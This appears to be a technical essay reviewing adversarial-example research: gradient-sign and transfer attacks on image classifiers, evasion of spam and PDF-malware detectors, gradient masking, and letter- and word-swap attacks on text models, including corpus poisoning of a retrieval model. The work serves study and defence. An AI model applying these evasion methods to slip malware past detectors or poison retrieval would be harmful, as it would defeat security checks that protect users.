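Softmax regression is also confident about inputs that contain no digit. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. A softmax model made errors on 59.8% of the images, with an average confidence of 70.8% on those errors. Linear scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and the softmax turns large differences between scores into high probabilities.

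### Linear models and sigmoid networks compared

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already compared softmax regression with neural networks on MNIST. They looked for the smallest change that would make a model misclassify each training image, rather than fixing the size of the change in advance. They measured distortion as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, which is the Euclidean distance divided by 28. Three of their models were softmax classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, and two were sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each.

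| Model | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Softmax, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, 100 units per layer | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, 200 units per layer | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The softmax model with the least weight decay is harder to fool than one of the two networks and easier to fool than the other. An attacker needs to change the images by about the same amount for all three, even though the networks make less than a quarter as many mistakes on clean test digits. This suggests that the nonlinearity of the hidden layers isn't the main source of the weakness, because otherwise the linear models should have been much harder to fool. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the networks had weaker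 weight decay than any of the softmax models.

Weight decay moved the boundaries away from the images but made the model less accurate. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the distortion by about 60% and lowered test accuracy by two percentage points. Raising it to 1, which Szegedy and colleagues chose as a deliberately extreme setting, increased the distortion to 0.14, but the model then misclassified one digit in five.

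The distances come from a search that balances the size of the perturbation against the loss for a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel between black and white. Szegedy and colleagues say that the search would be exact for a convex loss and is approximate for networks. With more than two classes, even a convex loss doesn't quite guarantee an exact result, because the smallest perturbation that reaches a given loss is not always the smallest that changes the label. The softmax distances may therefore be slightly too large. The networks' distances may be too large for the same reason, and also because their loss is not convex.

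Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial distortion. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits, which distorted them roughly sixteen times as much as their adversarial examples. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

### Transfer between the models

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model on the images they had made for all the others. The table gives the error rates, and its top row gives the error on clean training images.

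| Images made to fool | Softmax, 0.0001 | Softmax, 0.01 | Softmax, 1 | Sigmoid, 100 | Sigmoid, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Softmax, 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Softmax, 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Sigmoid, 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
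| Sigmoid, 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |
| None (noise of size 0.3) | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% |

Adversarial images made for the softmax model with the least weight decay produce 22.7% errors on the model with the most, but that model already gets 21.2% of clean images wrong. Small differences mean little, since noise of size 0.1 appeared to reduce one softmax model's error from 6.7% to 5.0%.

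Images made for the two more heavily penalised softmax models transferred best, including to the sigmoid networks, partly because they had the largest distortions. Noise more than twice as large caused only about 5% errors on the networks, compared with almost 50% for the images made for the most heavily penalised softmax model. Evidently, much of the error in a network with two hidden layers comes from the direction of the distortion, even when that direction is computed from a linear model.

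The low rates elsewhere in the table are partly due to how Szegedy and colleagues made the images. They looked for the smallest change that fools one model, so each image lies only just across that model's boundary. Another model whose boundary lies slightly further in the same direction will still classify the image correctly. A further experiment with sigmoid networks supports this explanation. The researchers split the 60,000 training digits into halves, trained two networks on one half and a third on the other, and attacked test images. When minimal images made for one network were tested on a network trained on the other half, they caused only 5.1% to 8.2% errors, compared with about 2% for clean images. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of size 0.1 caused less than 3%.

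The gradient-sign step uses its whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough, and it transfers much more reliably between softmax models. Papernot and colleagues trained five of them on separate sets of 10,000 digits and attacked each with a budget of 0.3. For every pair, more than 94% of the images made for one model fooled the other. For deep networks trained on the same five sets, the lowest rate was 49%. At a budget of 0.25, images made for a softmax model also fooled a linear support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the images made for any other type of model.

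They also attacked a digit classifier that they had trained through Amazon's machine-learning service, without access to its weights. They sent it 800 images, trained a substitute softmax model on its outputs, and used the substitute to compute gradient-sign steps. At a budget of 0.3, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images. The rate fell to 87.44% when the substitute was a deep network trained on the same number of outputs. The softmax substitute worked better because Amazon's model is also a softmax regression, which the service's documentation calls multinomial logistic regression.

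Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that if adversarial examples transfer between networks, training on them might improve accuracy in general. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a mixture of clean digits and a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples, and its test error fell below 1.2%. Weight decay alone gave 1.6%, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave about 1.3%. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

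### A thousand classes

Linear models classify digits easily but do very poorly on ImageNet. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2015) shrank 1.2 million photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a softmax classifier directly on the 12,288 colour values of each. The classifier had a thousand classes and 12.3 million weights. Its top prediction was correct for 3.0% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and the correct class was among its top five for about 10%.

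To make this model classify a photograph as a goldfish, Karpathy added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image. On a linear model, this attack needs neither backpropagation nor the true label. Unlike the gradient-sign step, it targets a chosen class and changes each pixel in proportion to that pixel's goldfish weight.

Adding c times the goldfish weights to the input raises the goldfish score by c times their squared Euclidean norm. The score of any other class changes by c times the dot product of its weights with the goldfish weights. The goldfish score therefore rises more than all 999 rival scores as long as no other class has much longer weights in a similar direction. In the three-class example, adding 0.08 times the weights of rival 1, a perturbation of (0.24, −0.16), raises rival 1's score to 1.04 and changes the label. The largest change is 0.24, slightly more than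 the minimum of 0.2.

Karpathy obtained hardly visible changes that gave the model almost any label he wanted, and found that he could start from random noise just as well as from a photograph. How visible the changes were depended on the regularisation, in this case weight decay:

- With strong regularisation, the weights formed smooth patterns and accuracy was 1.6%. The altered images looked noticeably different from the originals.
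- The most accurate model, at 3.0%, had noisier weights.
- With very weak regularisation, accuracy was 2.8%. The altered images were virtually indistinguishable from the originals, and the model gave the wrong class a confidence of 100%.

Karpathy suggests that regularisation helps by making the weights smaller, so that an image must change more to move a score by a given amount. This can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking all the weights and biases by the same factor leaves every boundary where it was. The size of the weights and biases alone could account for the 100% confidence. But regularisation must have moved the boundaries relative to the photographs for the altered images to need larger changes. The distances in the 2013 experiment show that it did so on MNIST.

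Karpathy judged the changes by eye and reported no distances. The model's low accuracy also limits what the experiment can show. It misclassified 97% of the unmodified photographs, so on most of them the attack only replaced one wrong label with another.

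## Malware detectors: a linear model and a sigmoid network

An attacker who alters an image of a handwritten digit can make any pixel lighter or darker. Spammers and malware writers have less freedom, because their messages must still sell something and their programs must still run. Researchers studied evasion by these attackers first, starting with linear classifiers.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, objected that learning methods treat data as independent of the person analysing it, although spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. They assumed the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear filter, using 500,000 Hotmail messages with more than 250,000 features. They measured the attacker's effort by multiplying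 the change in each feature by the difficulty of changing it, then summing the results. An attacker can lower a linear score with the least effort by changing the feature with the most weight relative to its difficulty. If all features are equally difficult to change, this is the L1 rule from logistic regression.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter by padding spam with words typical of legitimate email. Both filters give each word a fixed weight, so a given word lowers the spam score by the same amount in every message. Even without feedback from the filters, they got half of the blocked spam past either one.

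### Input gradients for three detectors

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended evasion to nonlinear classifiers by following the input gradient, a year before Goodfellow and colleagues published the gradient-sign step. The attacker starts from a malicious file x and lowers the detector's output g(x), which is high for malicious files and low for benign ones. It looks for the lowest output within the budget rather than stopping at the threshold, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just passes.

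For a linear detector, g(x) = w·x + b and the gradient is w, whatever the file.

A support vector machine (SVM) can be linear too, but it can also classify a file by its similarity to selected training files, the support vectors. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the similarity falls off exponentially with the squared Euclidean distance:

g(x) = sum over the support vectors i of αᵢyᵢkᵢ + b, where kᵢ = e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

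gradient = 2γ × sum over i of αᵢyᵢkᵢ(xᵢ − x)

Here αᵢ is a positive weight, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious support vector and −1 for a benign one, and γ sets how narrow the kernel is. Moving against the gradient takes the file away from malicious support vectors and toward benign ones. The nearest support vectors usually matter most because kᵢ shrinks quickly with distance.

The third detector is a neural network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a sigmoid output. Write aₖ for the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ for the weight from feature i to that unit, and wₖ for the weight from the unit to the score s:

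aₖ = σ(vₖ₁x₁ + vₖ₂x₂ + … + bₖ)

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

g = σ(s)

The slope of a sigmoid equals its output times one minus its output, so the chain rule gives

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) × sum over k of wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)vₖᵢ

The factor g(1 − g) comes from the output sigmoid and is the same for every feature. Each hidden unit has its own factor aₖ(1 − aₖ).

The attack is an iterated one that rescales the gradient to length one at each step, so every step covers the same distance.

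Biggio and colleagues first tried this on a linear SVM trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s. They limited the total change in brightness across all pixels to 19.6, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An unclipped gradient-sign step of 0.25 on a 784-pixel image makes a total change of 196, ten times as large. The SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7, although the image only faintly resembled one.

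### Keywords that an attacker can only add

Biggio and colleagues ran their main experiment on PDF files, which can carry malicious code. A PDF consists of linked objects, and keywords such as /OpenAction and /Comment identify each object's type. The detectors counted how often each keyword occurred. An attacker can't easily remove an object without corrupting the file, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The simulated attack could therefore only increase the counts. They limited the number of added keywords, which is the L1 norm of the change.

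Keyword counts are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. At each point, the attack picks the permitted neighbouring file that lowers the objective and whose change aligns best with the descent direction. The gradient entry for a keyword is a first-order estimate of how much adding it once changes the output.

The researchers collected 500 malicious files from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They randomly split these into 500 for training and 500 for testing, did this five times, and averaged the results. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords, and they capped every count at 100. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the number of allowed additions rose from 0 to 50. With about 250 benign files in a test set, 0.5% is roughly one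 file, so the exact threshold depended on very few examples.

Five to ten keyword additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM, however strongly it was regularised. The attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, which marks a file laid out for quick viewing over the web and is far more common in benign files than in malicious ones.

This is the L1 rule again, so the attack is exact for a linear score. Once a keyword reaches the cap, the attack moves on to the keyword with the next most negative weight. With a budget of at most 50 and a cap of 100, a file that starts with fewer than 50 copies of a keyword never reaches the cap. The choice of features contributed to the weakness, because an attacker could use each keyword only once if the detector recorded only whether it occurs.

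The RBF detector was somewhat harder to evade than the linear one, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either. Biggio and colleagues attributed the network's result to flat regions, where the gradient of g is close to zero. They wrote that the search essentially stopped after a few steps for most malicious files.

They also built attacks against a substitute model, trained on 100 files labeled by the detector, and tested them on the detector. The evasion rates were only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the detector.

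### A term for resembling benign files

Biggio and colleagues then changed the objective to reward resemblance to benign files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) × sum over n benign files of e^(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

Here d is the number of keywords by which two files differ, h sets how quickly the reward fades with distance, and λ sets the reward's weight. The second term, which they called mimicry, was meant to keep the search near real benign files, because a detector's output is unreliable in regions without training data.

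Mimicry made the attack on the linear detector less successful, because the search no longer took the most direct route. It made the attack on an RBF detector with γ = 1 much more successful, and improved the attack on the neural network even more. The first attack had therefore missed files within the budget that could evade the network.

The experiment's settings suggest why the term had so much influence. With λ = 500, h = 10 and the 50 nearest benign files, each benign file contributes e^(−d/10) to the gradient for every keyword on which it differs from the malware file, where d is the total number of keywords on which they differ. At a distance of 30 keywords, that is 0.05. The network's own gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about two billionths at a score of 20. The search on such a file therefore depends almost entirely on the benign files until the score falls enough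 for the network's gradient to matter.

### Does flatness explain the failure?

Like the factor q in logistic regression, g(1 − g) is positive and shared by all the features, so it doesn't change the gradient's direction or the ranking of the keywords. Rescaling the gradient to length one then cancels this factor. In exact arithmetic, the first step for a file with a score of 20 would be the same without the output sigmoid, so a flat output cannot by itself make the search choose the wrong keyword.

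The flat part of the sigmoid can make the search stop. Biggio and colleagues ended a search when the change in F fell below a small constant. Their inequality, as printed, would end the search after any successful step, so its two terms are presumably swapped and the intended rule stops when F has hardly decreased. The table shows how little g decreases on the flat part, even when the score falls by a full unit. Its last two columns give the slope g(1 − g) as computed in the two common number formats.

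| Score | Exact slope | Fall in g when the score falls by 1 | Slope in 32-bit arithmetic | Slope in 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.011 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000078 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Biggio and colleagues do not give the constant's value. If it were one millionth, the search would stop on any file with a score above about 14, even though the first step had lowered the score by a full unit.

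Rounding can stop the search before it begins. Although 32-bit arithmetic can represent two billionths, it rounds 1 minus two billionths to 1. The computer then evaluates 1 − g as exactly zero, so the gradient is all zeros and has no direction to rescale. This happens at scores above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and above about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rule that each new file must lower the objective fails in the same range, because g rounds to 1 both before and after the step.

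Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that a well-known defence, defensive distillation, depended on this kind of rounding. The defender trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division when the network is in use, which makes the scores about 100 times larger. For one such network, the absolute values of its ten scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The softmax saturated and most gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Earlier attacks failed as a result, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image.

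Saturation in the hidden layer can change which keyword ranks first, because each hidden unit has its own factor aₖ(1 − aₖ). A unit whose input is 0 has a slope of 0.25, while one whose input is 10 has a slope of 0.000045. The second unit therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if a few more keywords would switch it off.

Suppose a detector has two hidden units, and let A and B be the numbers of added copies of two keywords:

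s = 10σ(8 − A) + σ(−0.1B) − 5

The score starts at 5.5, and the file passes when it drops below zero. Initially, adding A lowers the score at a rate of 0.0034 per copy and adding B lowers it at 0.025, so B ranks first by gradient. But B can never lower the score by more than 0.5, whereas nine copies of A are enough to pass. A search that always adds the top-ranked keyword uses 34 copies of B before it switches to A, and needs 43 additions in total. With a budget of 40 the search fails, so the detector appears to withstand 40 additions, although its actual limit is eight.

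The RBF detector has a similar weakness, because each support vector's term in the gradient has its own factor kᵢ. In a one-dimensional example, a file is at 0, a malicious support vector at 1 and a benign one at 2, with equal weights and no bias, so the boundary is at 1.5. With γ = 0.2, the search moves right and crosses the boundary. With γ = 1, the benign support vector's term is too small at that distance to outweigh the malicious one's, so the search moves left, where the output approaches zero but stays positive.

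*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) showed the same behaviour on a two-feature dataset. With γ = 100, two test points reached the boundary. With γ = 10,000, they moved away from it or took far more steps, although both detectors classified every test point correctly. In experiments on digits and spam, a small decrease in γ caused a sudden jump in the attack's success. Han and Rubinstein propose a narrow kernel as a defence, but the mimicry result suggests that this defence may only mask gradients.

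It is unclear which of these mechanisms protected the PDF network. Biggio and colleagues write that the search could not begin on many files. Hidden saturation would usually send a search in a poor direction without preventing the first step, so the stopping rule or rounding seems the more likely cause on those files. Hidden saturation may also have contributed on files where the search ran for a few steps and then stopped.

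### Using the score instead of the probability

An attacker can remove the output part of the problem by taking the gradient of s instead of g:

∂s/∂xᵢ = sum over k of wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)vₖᵢ

The sigmoid rises with its input, so the score s and the output g rank all files in the same order. But a fall in the score from 20 to 19 changes s by 1 and g by only 3.5 billionths. The change in s is large enough to satisfy any sensible stopping rule, and nothing rounds to zero. Using s instead of g does not improve the attack on the example with keywords A and B, because its hidden factors remain.

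Carlini and Wagner repaired Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack by basing its objective on the scores. Dividing the scores by the training constant before the softmax also worked. Neither repair works for every attack. The gradient-sign step still failed on distilled networks after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

An attacker also has to choose which scores to compare when a classifier has several classes, but not when a detector has a single score. Carlini and Wagner describe an older attack that gives equal weight to a rise in any non-target class's score. It rejects a pixel that raises the target class's score by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's score by 15, although the second rise has practically no effect on the result.

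### Swapping letters and words

Adding a keyword changes a count by one. Swapping a letter suits a gradient less well, because there is nothing halfway between "a" and "4". Spammers were already swapping letters by hand. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of "cheap" written as "che4p".

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the input gradient to choose the swaps. A character-level classifier represents each position in a text as a list with one entry for every symbol, 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for the rest. Replacing a with b moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate is

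change in loss ≈ ∂loss/∂x_b − ∂loss/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two symbols at that position. One pass forward through the network and one backward give this estimate for every possible swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, measuring each swap directly would take 13,800 forward passes.

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a chain of swaps, because every later letter in the word shifts. It divides the estimate by the length of the combined change so that long chains aren't favored just for being long. To make several edits, it keeps the ten most promising texts at each stage and recomputes the gradient on each.

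The researchers attacked a classifier that sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They let the attack change up to 10% of the characters and barred any edit that produced another known word. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the researchers counted only errors made with a confidence of at least 0.9. With the minimum confidence set at 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% prediction of world news into a 95% prediction of science and technology. Human readers hardly noticed a difference, and their median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

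Swapping whole words worked much less well. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The rules excluded most replacements, so the low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the gradient ranked the words badly.

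If the score is a sum of one weight per symbol and position, the estimated change in score is exact for every swap. On other models, the estimate has two weaknesses, according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021). It assumes the loss is nearly linear around the text, and it rates each change as if the rest of the text stayed fixed. The first assumption is harder to defend for words than for pixels, because a word swap is not a small step.

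*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's estimated ranking of word swaps with the true ranking, on a model that retrieves documents for search queries. The gradient ranked the best swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. With tens of thousands of possible replacements, both figures are far above chance, but an attacker who always took the top-ranked swap would usually miss the best one.

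Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found the estimate less predictive when they used it to activate features inside a language model. Among the 1,024 top-ranked replacements, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimate also undervalued many useful replacements, particularly punctuation and formatting.

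The usual remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then measure the loss for each one. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) shortlists 50 replacements at each chosen position and keeps the original if none raises the loss. For a passage of 30 tokens (words or parts of words), Su and colleagues improved the shortlist by taking the top five replacements at every position instead of the top 150 at one random position. More than 85% of the time, their list contained the best candidate found by any of three methods, compared with less than 13% for the single-position list.

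Gradients can't be used to shortlist letters for every classifier. Many current models read tokens, and changing one letter can split a word into different tokens, so these models have no gradient for individual letters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents an attack that doesn't use gradients. It puts a space at each position in turn, measures the loss, and tries every character only at the positions where the loss rose most. The attack fooled a token-based news classifier on 98.51% of texts, with fewer than four edits on average.

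## Maxout networks and GoogLeNet

Saturated sigmoids in the malware detectors could leave an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. This seldom happens with deep image classifiers, because most use rectifiers or similar units, which pass a gradient back without shrinking it. Their designers chose such units because training needs a gradient too. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same choice exposes the networks to the fast gradient sign method.

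### Linearising the loss

Near an image x, any differentiable loss is close to a straight-line function of a small perturbation δ:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ

Here g is the input gradient at x. It takes the place of the weights in logistic regression, so by the same inequality, ε·sign(g) raises this estimate as much as any perturbation with max-norm at most ε. The attacker uses one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute g, then takes the sign of each entry.

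This calculation finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression. For a deep network, it finds the worst case for a linear approximation, which may be a poor guide if the slope changes before the perturbation reaches its full size. With more than two classes, the gradient also combines the effects of all the competing classes, as it does in softmax regression.

CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks, includes the method. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes it as linearising the loss around the input, but the printed formula omits the sign function and multiplies ε by the raw gradient. That would be a different attack, whose step shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

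If the loss is smooth, the error of the first-order approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size. But in a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero. As long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit from one to the other, the network's scores change linearly and the first-order estimate of every score is exact. When a unit switches, the slope changes abruptly.

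### A network with two hidden units

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network with two rectifier units, A and B:

A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.3)

s = 3A − 2B + 0.5

For the image (0.6, 0.5), both units output 0.2 and the score is 0.7. If the true class is the positive one, the network classifies the image correctly and assigns that class a probability of 66.8%.

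The backward pass starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, 0.668 − 1 = −0.332. Both units are on, so their gradients are their weights, (1, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. The score's gradient is 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (−1, 1) = (5, 1). Multiplying it by −0.332 gives the loss's gradient, (−1.66, −0.33). Both entries are negative, so the gradient-sign step darkens both pixels.

| Perturbation | A | B | Predicted score | Actual score |
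|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−0.2, −0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With a budget of 0.05, no permitted perturbation can switch off either unit, so the network is linear throughout the permitted square. The proof for two-class linear scores therefore applies, and the fast gradient sign step is the worst permitted perturbation. The same is true for every budget below 0.1.

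With a budget of 0.2, the linear calculation predicts that the step will change the label, but it doesn't, because unit A switches off halfway through the step. After that, darkening both pixels equally has no effect on B either, so the score stays at 0.1 as the budget grows to 0.5. Darkening only x₁ by 0.2 would change the label. This is the worst perturbation within the budget, and it lies on an edge of the permitted square, whereas a linear score always has a worst perturbation at a corner.

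An iterated attack with five steps of 0.04 succeeds. Its third step switches A off, and the gradient at the new point depends on B alone. The last two steps therefore darken x₁ and brighten x₂, and the score ends at −0.22.

### Easy to train, easy to perturb

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to succeed on large networks, although the example alone suggests it would fail, since a large network has far more units that might switch. They expected this because rectifiers, maxout units and LSTMs (networks for sequences such as text) are all deliberately close to linear, which makes them easier to train. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so it too is linear until a different sum becomes the largest.

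Backpropagation computes both the weight gradients used in training and the input gradients used in the attack. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so ten layers of sigmoids multiply the gradient by at most 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth, before the weights are taken into account. An active rectifier has a slope of 1 at any depth. A design that keeps the weight gradients usable for training therefore also keeps the input gradients usable for an attacker.

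The argument extends to sigmoid networks, because people tune them carefully so that their units mostly stay out of saturation. For an input z near zero, the sigmoid is close to the straight line 0.5 + z/4. The line is off by 0.02 at z = 1 and by 0.12 at z = 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw a fundamental tension between making networks easy to train and making them use nonlinearity to resist perturbation. They hoped better training procedures might one day remove this tension.

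### What one step did to deep networks

The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after one gradient-sign step. A single photograph is not evidence of how often the attack works. The step changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which is about one brightness level of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale. This meets the strict requirement that a perturbation be too small for the file format to record, while the 0.25 used on MNIST does not.

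The error rates come from smaller images than GoogLeNet's. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of this kind get about 1% of clean digits wrong. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. That budget isn't comparable with today's usual 8/255, because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the photographs to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

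Softmax regression had an error rate of 99.9% under the same attack on MNIST. This comparison doesn't show that the maxout network is more robust, because the step is only an approximation on a deep network and a stronger attack might have caused errors on the remaining 10.6% of digits.

These rates only partly support the claim that networks are nearly linear. If the loss bent sharply in every direction close to each image, a single long step would seldom work, so the high rates are evidence against extreme nonlinearity. But they don't show that the loss rises in a straight line, because the attack works whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step.

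Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the gradient-sign direction, varying ε from negative to positive, and plotted the maxout network's ten scores. The scores form long straight segments with visible bends. Once the predicted label becomes wrong, it stays wrong over a wide range of ε, and the scores grow extreme as ε increases. At least for that digit, this contradicts the idea that adversarial examples occupy only tiny regions of input space.

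A maxout network takes only weighted sums and maxima, so its scores are piecewise linear along any line through the space of images. The straight segments alone therefore prove little. Their length matters, because a piecewise linear network could have bent hundreds of times over the same distance.

Long segments also mean that, as in softmax regression, scores keep growing far from the training data. A maxout network failed the noise test on 98.35% of images, compared with 59.8% for softmax regression, and its average confidence on those errors was 92.8%. Replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids lowered the error rate to 68%. On CIFAR-10-sized noise, a convolutional maxout network made the same kind of error on 93.4% of images. Adding one gradient step to the noise made the network assign it to a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for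 frogs and trucks.

### A less linear model, a generative model and an ensemble

If near-linearity causes the weakness, a strongly nonlinear model should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial-basis-function (RBF) network with no hidden layers. Like the RBF malware detector, it relies on similarity, so it gives a digit a high probability only if the image is close to a stored template.

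A gradient-sign step of 0.25 made this network misclassify 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence on the errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It made no confident errors on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such networks as immune to adversarial examples because their confidence drops when they make mistakes. This property is weaker than robustness as usually defined, since more than half of the labels were wrong. The 55.4% is also only a lower bound, because a gradient can point the wrong way around a narrow template, as it did for the RBF malware detectors.

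RBF networks also generalise badly, because a template doesn't match a digit that has moved or changed shape much. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to solve this with deep RBF networks and other models built on squared terms. Every model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack had a high error on its training data. These failures are informal evidence for the tension between training and robustness, though they depend on the training methods of 2014.

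Two further experiments addressed rival explanations. One explanation was that ordinary classifiers only learn to tell classes apart, and that a generative model, which learns what the data look like, could distinguish real digits from fake ones. The experiment tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can classify digits without a separate classifier. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of digits altered by a step of 0.25. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" acknowledges that some other kind of generative training might still help.

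The other explanation was that adversarial examples result from quirks of individual networks, which averaging should cancel. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by training twelve maxout networks on MNIST with different random seeds and combining their predictions. A step computed for the whole ensemble caused 91.1% errors, and a step computed for just one member caused 87.9%. Averaging therefore gave almost no protection, even against an attacker who had only one of the networks. All twelve were trained on the same digits, so the experiment is weak evidence about ensembles of models with less in common.

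### Why different networks make the same mistake

The same adversarial examples can also fool networks trained on different data, as the 2013 experiments found. On the linear account, this happens because adversarial examples occupy broad regions of input space. A perturbation works if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient, so the same one can fool many networks whose gradients are only roughly similar.

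This explains why two networks might both be wrong, but not why they tend to choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that present-day networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier's weights hardly depend on which training images are used, so the directions that fool it should be equally stable.

To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and ran them through a softmax classifier and the shallow RBF network. The table covers only the adversarial digits that the maxout network misclassified.

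| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the maxout network's wrong class | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Chose it, counting only digits that the second model also got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the upper row by the lower gives each model's error rate on these digits, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the RBF network. The lower row is the fairer test of agreement, and softmax regression scores much higher on it than the RBF network, as the linear account predicts.

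The RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also well above the 11% or so expected from random guessing among nine wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the RBF network picked softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, and concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike. A damaged 4 resembles a 9 more than a 0, and almost any digit classifier would reflect this. In that case, only softmax regression's additional 30 percentage points of agreement would be evidence for a shared linear classifier, and that comparison is loose because the two models made their errors on different sets of digits.

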